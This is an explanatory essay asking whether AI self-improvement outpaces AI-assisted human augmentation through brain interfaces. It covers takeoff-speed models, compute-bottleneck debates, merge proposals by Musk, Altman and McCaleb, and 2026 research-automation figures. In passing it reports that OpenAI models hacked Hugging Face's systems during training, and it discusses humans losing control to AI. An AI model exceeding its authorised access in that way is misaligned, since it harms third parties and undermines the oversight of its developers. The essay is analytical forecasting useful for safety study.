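# Whether AI improves itself faster than it can improve augmented humans

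## The two processes being compared and where the question came from

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then build better ones themselves. Human augmentation is the attempt to increase people's abilities by altering or extending their bodies. One branch uses brain interfaces, which are devices that read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both. Advanced AI could speed up both kinds of work. Whether people who link their brains to AI could then keep up with AI operating without humans depends largely on how quickly each process repeats and where each one stops.

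### AI that builds better AI

Researchers at an AI company think up changes to a model's design or training, write the code, run experiments and keep what works. If AI systems could do all of this, a better model would be a better researcher and would produce the next model sooner. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a self-described speculative analysis, defines full automation as replacing every human researcher at a company with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the person it replaces and thinking 30 times as fast. In theory, that provides as much thinking as 900 researchers for every one replaced.

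Much of the debate concerns software-only self-improvement, in which AI systems raise AI capability through better algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. Those chips supply the compute, or processing capacity, for running experiments and AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) counts as software progress both doing old tasks about as well with less compute or data and doing tasks that earlier systems did worse or could not do. Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on the returns to software research (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It speeds up if r is above 1.

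Takeoff is the period between AI that roughly matches human researchers and AI that far exceeds them. Some people expect it to last months and others years. Much of the disagreement about augmentation is about how long takeoff will last.

### AI that builds better brain interfaces

AI could also do neuroscience and device engineering. OpenAI described this plan in *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026), when it invested in the start-up, which wants to link brains and AI at much higher bandwidth than existing devices do. AI is supposed to speed up the bioengineering, neuroscience and device work, and also to run inside the finished product, interpreting the user's intent from weak and noisy signals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a co-founder of Merge Labs in a personal capacity.

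Only about a hundred people have received an implanted brain interface, all in clinical trials, and at least 21 of them have a device from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). The first Neuralink recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down by an accident in 2016. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story for *Life* magazine, a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull in January 2024 and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that commands movement. He can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Each site where such a device reads or writes neural activity is called a channel.

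Arbaugh operates a computer, whereas a merged human, for this comparison, would be a person whose living brain is linked to AI through a brain interface and who works with that AI as one system. Nobody has yet shown such a person outperforming AI on its own.

When AI improves AI, developers can put the new system to work on the next round of research as soon as they have trained and tested it. When AI improves a brain interface, the new device has to go into or onto somebody's head. The wearer then has to heal from any surgery, learn to use the device, and report problems that may take months to appear. Merged humans could help design the next interface, but each version would still have to be tried in living people. Some companies hope to avoid surgery. Bridge Neurotech, a rival of Merge Labs, is working on a wearable that uses ultrasound to track blood flow, which follows neural activity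 closely. Its users would have no wound to heal, but they would still need time to learn the device, and regulators would still want to know the effects of a year of use.

Whole brain emulation would use a software model of a particular brain instead of the living brain. The model would be detailed enough to think as that brain does, and its operators could copy it and run it faster, like any other program.

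### Amdahl's law

A simple formula captures what waiting does to a fast process. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, but it holds for any project. Let s be the incompressible share, the fraction of a project's calendar time that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as healing or months of follow-up. Let k be the factor by which everything else speeds up. Then

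total speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

and however large k becomes, the total speed-up is at most 1/s. With made-up figures:

- A device project takes 10 years, of which 4 are healing and follow-up, so s = 0.4.
- Unlimited thinking speed still leaves those 4 years, a total speed-up of 1/0.4 = 2.5.

Most of the time saved comes from the first increases in AI speed. AI that thinks 30 times as fast shortens this project to 4.2 years, and making the AI another 30 times faster saves only about ten more weeks.

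Software research can't be compressed entirely either, because experiments and training runs take time on a fixed stock of chips. But a better algorithm can shorten the next training run, while a one-year follow-up still takes a year.

### Altman and Musk on merging

The idea that people should join with AI rather than compete with it is older than any of the companies above, but two men did much to shape its current form. In *The Merge* (2017), Altman reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley for the year when humans and machines would merge fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the process had already begun, with phones and search engines steering what people do and think. He argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it is better to have one team, and he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans might turn out to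 be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a larger one and then has nothing more to do.

Altman used "merge" very loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. That makes his claim hard to use in judging whether merged humans could keep up with AI, since a friendship with a chatbot adds nothing obvious to what the chatbot can do. In the same essay, he described a feedback loop in which people run AI on more computing power and the AI works out how to build better chips. He did not ask whether the human half of the merge would improve at a similar rate. In a later blog post, which TechRadar covered, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly".

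Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 and has made a more specific case, most fully in interviews for Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why article *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He argues that AI will far surpass human intelligence, and that people communicate with machines very slowly, especially when they put information out by typing with two thumbs on a phone. In his view, if the link stays that slow, the AI will carry on without people, and the more separate it is from them, the more likely it is to turn on them. A fast enough link would make the AI part of the person, related to the cortex (the brain's outer layer, which does most deliberate thinking) much as the cortex is related to the older regions that produce hunger and fear. Billions of such people would then decide the future together. Musk ruled out genetic enhancement as too slow, because a child takes twenty years to grow up.

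He also saw that the plan could fail because of timing. He told Urban that nobody should develop superintelligence "too far before" a merged interface exists. In an interview reported by Inverse, he said Neuralink had to succeed before digital superintelligence or not long after it.

Urban objected to Musk that even with a whole-brain interface, a person would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk replied that raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". The plan depends on a stronger claim than that. By the figures Musk later gave in Fortune (2024), people communicate at a few bits per second and AI at terabits per second, which is several hundred billion times faster. An interface a million times faster than typing with thumbs would still leave AI a few hundred thousand times faster, and it would not shorten the time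 the person takes to think of what to send.

Kenneth Shepard, who researches brain interfaces at Columbia University, raised a more practical objection in Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). He said surgical implants for healthy people were a long shot in the near future because the US Food and Drug Administration approves an implant only where the benefits far outweigh the risks of surgery. Treating paralysis meets that test much more easily than helping people think alongside AI. In 2017 Musk forecast that people without disabilities would be using the technology in 8 to 10 years, so by 2027 at the latest. As of October 2026 the implants are still in clinical trials.

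Some people still hold this ambition despite these doubts. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) republished part of a report on a TED talk in which D. Scott Phoenix predicted that colleagues would get brain chips first and that the advantages would then be "hard to compete with". His prediction is about competition between people. A brain chip could give someone an advantage over their colleagues and still leave them far behind AI.

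### McCaleb's two clocks

In *We have to Upgrade* (2023), the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb framed the idea as a race and put dates on it. He argued from four premises: artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) is inevitable; unaugmented humans will lose control soon after it arrives; aligning it with what humans care about will be very hard and the result will be unstable; and even if alignment worked, people are not wise enough for the power it would give them. He concluded that no outcome is good for humans unless they become superintelligent themselves, and that the task is to keep control long enough for that to happen.

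He then estimated two periods, both starting in 2023. He put the time until humans can upgrade at about 15 years, with very large error bars. He put the time until humans lose control at about 6 years, made up of 3 to 4 years until AGI and another 2 to 3 after that. On those estimates, humans would lose control about nine years before they could upgrade.

McCaleb listed ways to change each timeline. More people, money and status for the field would shorten the upgrade, and so would AGI that is good at science and stays aligned long enough to help. This last item is the second loop, and Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much it would have to speed up the work. If AGI arrives after 3 to 4 years, 11 to 12 years of upgrade work remain, which must fit into the 2 to 3 years before control is lost. That requires a speed-up of between 3.7 and 6 times. Even if AGI did all the compressible work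 instantly, the incompressible work would have to be less than about a quarter of what remained in the best case and a sixth in the worst.

Readers of the post criticized the 15-year figure more than the 6-year one. One thought the chance of an upgrade on that schedule was essentially zero, because no method reliably enhances chimpanzees, and even if one did, adaptation, ethical review and human studies would take about 15 years. Another, who had left a neuroscience PhD for AI safety, thought extra effort would do more to delay the loss of control than to speed up enhancement research.

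### Shulman's reply

The objection to McCaleb's plan that most influenced the present comparison came from Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on AI risk. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Shulman (2023) accepted that cognitive enhancement could help with alignment if it reached many people before AGI. He doubted that the available methods would deliver much by then, and he denied that they could let people keep up with AGI for more than "a few weeks or months". He argued that AI research would rapidly improve the AI while human brains stayed much the same, so a human joined to an AI would become, in effect, an AI system, with nearly all of its capability coming from the machine.

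Shulman therefore thought interfaces would be valuable only if they led to better early decisions, such as aligning the first AGI successfully, and he was sceptical even of that use. He reasoned that giving an AI read and write access to human brains looks like a bad idea if people do not trust it, and that an AI that is trying to help will understand ordinary speech very well. In his view the bottleneck is how fast humans think, which more bandwidth does not change. Musk directly disagrees, and the dispute is partly empirical because it depends on whether people have far more worth sending than they can currently communicate.

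Shulman did see one special use for brain interfaces, which might detect lies or alter motivation so that American and Chinese leaders could verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AGI treaty. He expected large gains in intelligence to be hard to get in adults, because much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development. Genetic engineering would act on that stage, but would take decades to matter.

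He rated whole brain emulation higher. He thought advanced AGI could develop it quickly, and that it would probably be far more potent than interfaces because the people running an emulation could speed it up, copy it and gradually enhance it. The danger is that researchers who understood pieces of the brain well enough might use that knowledge to build brain-inspired AGI before anyone had emulated a particular person. He therefore saw emulation as something to attempt with the help of early AGI.

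Shulman gives no calculation for his figure of weeks or months. The figure assumes that AI improves very fast once it can do its own research, and that brains barely improve in the same period. The first assumption implies a short takeoff. If takeoff lasted ten years, his argument would still support the same conclusion, but augmented humans could keep up with AI for much longer than a few months.

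### Two different aims

Part of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating two possible goals of augmentation. Musk wants merged humans to be the permanent equals of AI, and Altman's single team and McCaleb's superintelligent humans seem to require something similar. Shulman sets a much lower standard, asking whether enhanced people could help for a while, when the decisions that steer the transition are being made.

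A merged human is relevant as long as their participation makes the whole system perform better than AI alone, and the relevance window is the period in which merged humans, once they exist, stay relevant. To be permanent equals, merged humans would need a window that never closes, so their contribution would have to keep growing as the AI improves. For temporary help, a short window may be enough if it is open when the important choices come up. Six months of better judgement would be very valuable while a laboratory is deciding how to train its first AI researchers, but nearly worthless two years later. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay in favour of merging, shows how easily the two aims can be confused. It presents augmentation as probably the only way for people to keep up with what AI unleashes, then concedes that nobody knows whether it will let them keep pace.

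Evidence against permanent equality with AI is therefore not automatically evidence against temporary help. A hard limit on what a brain can do rules out permanent equality however early the interface arrives. Temporary help depends more on timing, and even an excellent interface provides none if it arrives after takeoff.

### What the comparison needs

Four of the quantities concern arrival. Let T be the length of takeoff and D the years of interface development still to do when takeoff begins, counted at the ordinary human pace. With s and k as before, merged humans appear during takeoff only if

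D × (s + (1 − s)/k) < T

and since k can at best remove the second term, they are certain to miss it whenever s × D is longer than T.

Even if the interface arrives in time, the length of the relevance window depends on how much a merged human adds on the first day and how quickly AI alone passes that level. The value of r affects both that speed and T, so a fast software loop leaves less time to build the interface and less time in which it is useful.

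D is the one number here that people can reduce before takeoff starts, because AI won't have to compress any years of follow-up completed by then.

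## How AI improves its own software

The length of takeoff depends largely on how quickly AI systems can improve the software AI runs on. Researchers do this work in repeated cycles, and the slowest step determines how long each cycle takes.

### One turn of the loop

A round of improvement starts with an idea for building or training a model better, such as a new architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts) or a cleaner set of training text. Someone codes the idea, and the company tests it on a small model, using chips it already has, then on larger models if the small one improves. Ideas that keep working are used to build the next big model, which can join the research once the company has trained it. If the new model needs half as much compute for the same quality of thinking, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips or use the saved compute to train a smarter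 model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *When AI builds itself* how its staff's coding has changed. They wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they used agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, to write and edit whole files.

Training is usually the slowest step. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) say that the main phase, pretraining, keeps large data centres busy for several months for the most powerful models. An improvement cycle that includes a new pretraining run therefore takes at least that long. Other cycles are much shorter, because developers can also improve a finished model with fine-tuning (a brief extra round of training), better prompts, or programs that let it use tools. Eth and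 Davidson estimated in early 2025 that all these improvements combined were halving the compute needed for a given result about every six months. They guessed that full automation might cut the halving time to a month or two.

Long training runs would probably delay an acceleration without preventing it, because better methods also shorten training. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers find a 30-fold gain in efficiency. They could use a factor of 3 to finish in 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a bigger model. Part of every gain would then go to speed instead of ability. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden accounted for this in one version of the simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and their main conclusion held.

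The chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it. Eth and Davidson put the number at hundreds of thousands for a leading model of early 2025 and at many millions within a few years. At first, each copy may do much less work than a person. If the first AI that can do all of an expert's work needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of the expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. Later gains in efficiency would raise that figure.

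### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for research in which new ideas get harder to find, and it applies to software too. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking a fixed stock of chips can produce, and let E be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well research effort adds up when many researchers work at once. It is below 1 because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.

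While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much thinking. Putting A in place of E gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Each improvement takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller. The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β, so the dividing line is at r = 1.

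Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of software after full automation takes one month. Each doubling then takes about 7% less time than the previous one if β is 0.5, and about 15% more if β is 0.8.

| Doublings of software | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 1 month | 1 month |
| The tenth | 16 days | 3.5 months |
| The first ten together (about 1,000-fold) | 7.5 months | 20 months |
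| The first twenty together (about a million-fold) | 11 months | 8.4 years |

After three months, software would be about 9 times better with r at 1.2 and about 6 times better with r at 0.75, a fairly small difference. The value of r matters much more in the second and third years.

Even a loop that is slowing down can produce large gains early on. Eth and Davidson give an example with r at 0.7 and no loss from parallel work (λ = 1). The first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which is roughly a 30-fold improvement in a bit under a year. They think this is similar to the recent yearly growth in the best AI systems' capabilities from software, better chips and higher spending combined. Their example, though, starts from AI that already does research as well as people. With r at 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than 5.

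With r at 1.2, the equation also implies that infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 months. That is impossible, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. At some point r has to fall below 1, and at the physical limit it has to be zero.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. That is about 1.4 doublings for each doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson list Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems.

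All these estimates come from years in which the stock of chips was growing. For a fixed stock, Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was about 0.5 to 2, which leaves open whether the loop would speed up.

Davidson and Houlden took the figure for image recognition and adjusted it step by step to fit an AI company that has just automated its research.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, from Epoch's data | 1.4 |
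| Efficient training can also produce smarter models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to ever larger hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The answer depends on the two upward steps. Without them, the downward steps bring r to about 0.4. The case for the first upward step is that a company with a better training method will usually build a smarter model, not just a cheaper copy of the old one, and smarter researchers contribute more. That seems right, but the size of the step is a judgement. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2.

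They then allowed r to be up to three times higher or lower than 1.2, so between 0.4 and 3.6, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which they report as a chance of about 60% that progress would speed up after automation. That estimate therefore depends on how wide they made the range.

### The Forethought simulations

To turn r into a forecast, Davidson and Houlden also needed to know how fast the loop starts and how far it can run.

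The first of these is the initial speed-up, the factor by which software research accelerates on the day AI takes over all of it. Full automation, as Davidson and Houlden define it, provides 900 times as much thinking, but they expect a smaller speed-up because some parallel effort is wasted and research has to wait for experiments. They compared several methods of estimating it. Five AI researchers' answers implied about a 10-fold speed-up when they were asked directly and about 28-fold when they were asked about each source of gain separately. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They assumed that software had recently been doubling every three months, so in the median case the first doubling takes about 11 days.

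Estimating the distance to the limits of software took more guesswork. They assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10^28 calculations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24. That suggests software could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning efficiency. They then added gains beyond the human level, from sources such as better teaching material and learning rules that biological synapses cannot follow. The total was 6 to 16 factors of ten, which they count as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They call this a "massive remaining uncertainty".

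In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, the loop speeds up for only the first sixth of those doublings and slows down for the rest.

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. The chances of the same progress in less than four months are about 40% and 10%. For comparison, they note that about three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2 from the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that model from o3, which reasons at length before it answers.

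The 60% chance of three years of AI progress in one year depends less on runaway growth than it may seem. The estimate assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from more compute, so getting three years of progress from software alone takes six years of software progress. Software research would have to go six times as fast for a year, and there is about a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is larger than that. Research that starts that fast only has to keep going for a year without slowing much. Ten years of progress in one is much harder, because software research would have to go 20 times as fast on average. That takes a high r and a distant limit as well as a fast start.

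The scenario holds chips constant throughout, which makes the results too low if companies keep buying more. Other assumptions push the results up. Less capable AI may have found the easy improvements before full automation, though the main conclusion also held in a version with gradual automation. More importantly, the scenario excludes pauses for people to understand new systems or check that they are safe. OpenAI, for example, stopped some training in 2026 after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

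### Whether thinking can replace chips

The simulations hold the compute for experiments fixed and assume that extra thinking stays useful no matter how much is added. Sceptics say that machine learning is experimental, so nobody knows whether an idea works until they test it. Once AI has designed every experiment as well as possible, more AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips.

Economists describe this with the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which gives the output from two inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights on both inputs, it gives the pace of software research as

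pace = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute for experiments and L is thinking, both as multiples of today's amount. The parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and when ρ is below zero research needs both. If ρ is −0.2, K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, then L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace of research approaches a limit of (½)^(−5), or 32 times today's pace.

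| ρ | Pace with 900 times the thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | no ceiling |

Epoch made the objection using ρ = −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing. At that value, a fixed stock of chips could not produce three years of AI progress in one year, because that takes a sixfold pace and the ceiling is 5.7 times. Once research nears its ceiling, more thinking no longer helps (E^λ in the growth equation stops rising), but improvements keep getting harder to find (A^(−β) keeps shrinking), so the pace falls again.

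Davidson argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a reply to Epoch, that factory data are a poor guide to AI research. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by only about a factor of two, whereas AI improving its own software would raise the ratio of thinking to compute by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, while AI would provide smarter and faster ones too. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that a company would progress about six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one than if they were all average.

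Davidson also argues that the number of possible experiments isn't fixed, because more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, and so grow as the models do. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress did not slow down. This is a reasonable point but not a conclusive one, because the number of researchers and the total amount of compute both rose steeply over the same decade, and either could have made up for the loss of large experiments.

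Finally, he argues that research needs only one route that works. If large experiments are the bottleneck, AI researchers could turn to small experiments, better data or better tools around existing models. The CES formula assumes instead that a shortage of one input holds back everything.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so that a shortage of chips would slow the loop only in its later stages. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software gains equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute will arrive within a year on existing chips. The table shows that −0.2 and 0 already give results that differ threefold (10 against 30) when AI provides 900 times the thinking, though Davidson treats the difference as small early on.

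Even at the sceptics' value of ρ = −0.4, full automation makes software research almost five times as fast. That value mainly rules out a long acceleration afterwards.

### What the companies' own spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies substitute between compute and staff, instead of using an estimate from manufacturing. They gathered 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, and looked at how the mix of compute and staff changed as their prices changed.

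Whitfill and Wu measured the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, thinking can largely replace compute, and a software-only acceleration is possible. If σ is below 1, the acceleration requires β to be negative, so improvements would have to get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

The first calculation put σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute, at 2.58, which suggests that thinking replaces compute easily. The second gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

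The two calculations disagree because they measure compute differently. The first counts raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, while companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. That means they were using compute in place of labor. The second counts experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

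So the answer depends on whether research needs compute in general or large experiments, and spending data cannot show which. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. As a result, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in their data, which they acknowledge could badly distort the second calculation. The one-third figure may also be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that in 2024 OpenAI put only 10% of its research and development compute into final training runs and 90% into experiments.

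### Algorithms that need scale

Chips could also hold back the loop in a way that these estimates of substitution don't measure. Some algorithms are only worth using in very large training runs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could discover them and gain nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that software gains can depend on training compute. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others found that pretraining efficiency improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. An extreme case shows how compute can limit software gains. Let T be training compute, let A be the quality of the algorithms, and suppose AI capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 1,000 and researchers raise A from 10 to 1,000, capability rises a hundredfold. If they then raise A from 1,000 to a million, capability doesn't change until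 the company gets more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues don't think this rules out a fast software loop. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because companies kept building bigger data centres and wanted ways to use them. If chips became scarce, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well on small runs, as academics with little compute already do, though nobody knows how many such methods exist. Davidson and Houlden allow for the problem by cutting r from 3 to 1.7, a much smaller reduction than the extreme case implies.

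### What companies measured in 2026

Most of the evidence above comes from years when AI did little research. Since then the companies have published some measurements of their own.

In September 2026, Anthropic released a prototype index of research automation that uses a scale from Epoch, running from level 0 (AI plays no part) to level 5 (AI works with no human involved). At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It worked at level 3 (close collaboration with people) or higher on more than 90%, and at level 5 on none.

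An obvious weakness of the method is that Anthropic used its own AI to grade its own AI. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude studied how staff did each one, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be only a grading error, but the exact figure is uncertain.

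The index also doesn't measure speed. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Other figures from the company are much larger. Engineers surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold, and the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

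Amdahl's law could explain much of the gap. Human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If coding had become eight times faster and research as a whole less than twice as fast, more than about 40% of the original work would have to be work that AI has not sped up. Lines of code are a rough measure of speed, though, because AI may write longer code than people.

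### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The growth equation assumes that research effort doubles whenever software does. That assumption holds after full automation, but today's research still depends on people and experiments. Cunningham and other economists calculated how much AI progress would have to raise research effort for the loop to speed up without any growth in staff or chips.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests of AI capability into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example. Based on past models, each doubling of software efficiency adds an estimated 4.5 points. The number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, called r, is estimated at about 1, since algorithms have improved roughly threefold a year while research staff and compute for experiments also grew roughly threefold. With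 r at 1, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling have to double research effort, or the next doubling will take longer. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues have no direct measurement of how much each point speeds up engineers, so they make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If the fourfold speed-up in Anthropic's survey were correct, each of those 16 points would have added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. If the true speed-up is below twofold, as Anthropic's August report suggests, each point added less than 5%.

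Both estimates are below the 15% threshold, so the loop doesn't yet seem to sustain itself, but the threshold is uncertain. The paper also lists a 2026 Epoch estimate that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year when everything after pretraining is included. With that figure, r would be about 2 and the threshold about 7%, so only the 9% estimate would exceed it. The threshold could also be higher than 15% if research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, because r would then be lower. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

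A different method in the same paper gives a more sceptical answer. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a factor for how much a smarter model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older estimates put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, companies would have to spend about half of their research budget on running AI to reach 15%, and at 0.15 they would have to spend all of it. Cunningham and colleagues have no data on the actual share but think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

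Researchers' spending on AI agents seems to be rising quickly. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from near zero in February to about $600 by late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend about $150,000 over a working year.

Two members of the group wrote about the paper in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests how capable AI systems are. They described their calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft. They discussed several reasons why an acceleration might not last, but found none of the evidence overwhelming and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

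### Where more AI labour stops helping

The loop also depends on how much a company gains from each extra dollar it spends on AI labour. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR interviewed two of them and estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make training another 1% faster. Most of that time went on ideas that failed.

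METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from a version that people had already improved many times, and let each spend up to $10,000. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their performance levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than it does for people.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains the pattern by comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly takes all the apples it can reach, and after that more robots of the same height don't help. If AI research works like this, running more copies of a model adds little, and continued self-improvement depends on each new model finding improvements that the last one couldn't. The contest covers only one small problem, though, and companies have released more capable models since METR published the results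 in July 2026.

AI may also be able to improve only some parts of the software. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute for training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too. They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. A new architecture is harder to check because testing it can take a large experiment.

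They also separate the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. The software loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could improve very quickly at coding, mathematics and algorithm design while improving more slowly at work with slow or ambiguous feedback. If so, a fast software loop would speed up work on brain interfaces less than it speeds up AI research, because interfaces have to be shown to work in living people.

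## How far AI could speed up the development of brain interfaces

Companies that make brain interfaces also improve them in a loop. Their engineers design a device, build it, test it in animals and then in people, find out what went wrong and change the design. Much of this is thinking, which AI could do faster. The rest is waiting for tissue to heal or for something to fail.

### One turn of the interface loop

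Engineers designing an implant decide how many electrodes to use, how thin to make the threads that carry them, and how a chip in the skull will transmit the signals. Neuralink's current implant, the N1, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026). For an ultrasound device, engineers choose the chips that send and receive sound and write the software that turns echoes into a picture of blood flow.

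The company then has to manufacture the device reliably, test it in animals, and get permission to operate on people. Neuralink's log of announcements gives an idea of how long this takes. Neuralink published a design in October 2019, showed a monkey playing a video game by thought in April 2021, and first implanted a device in a person 33 months later, in January 2024.

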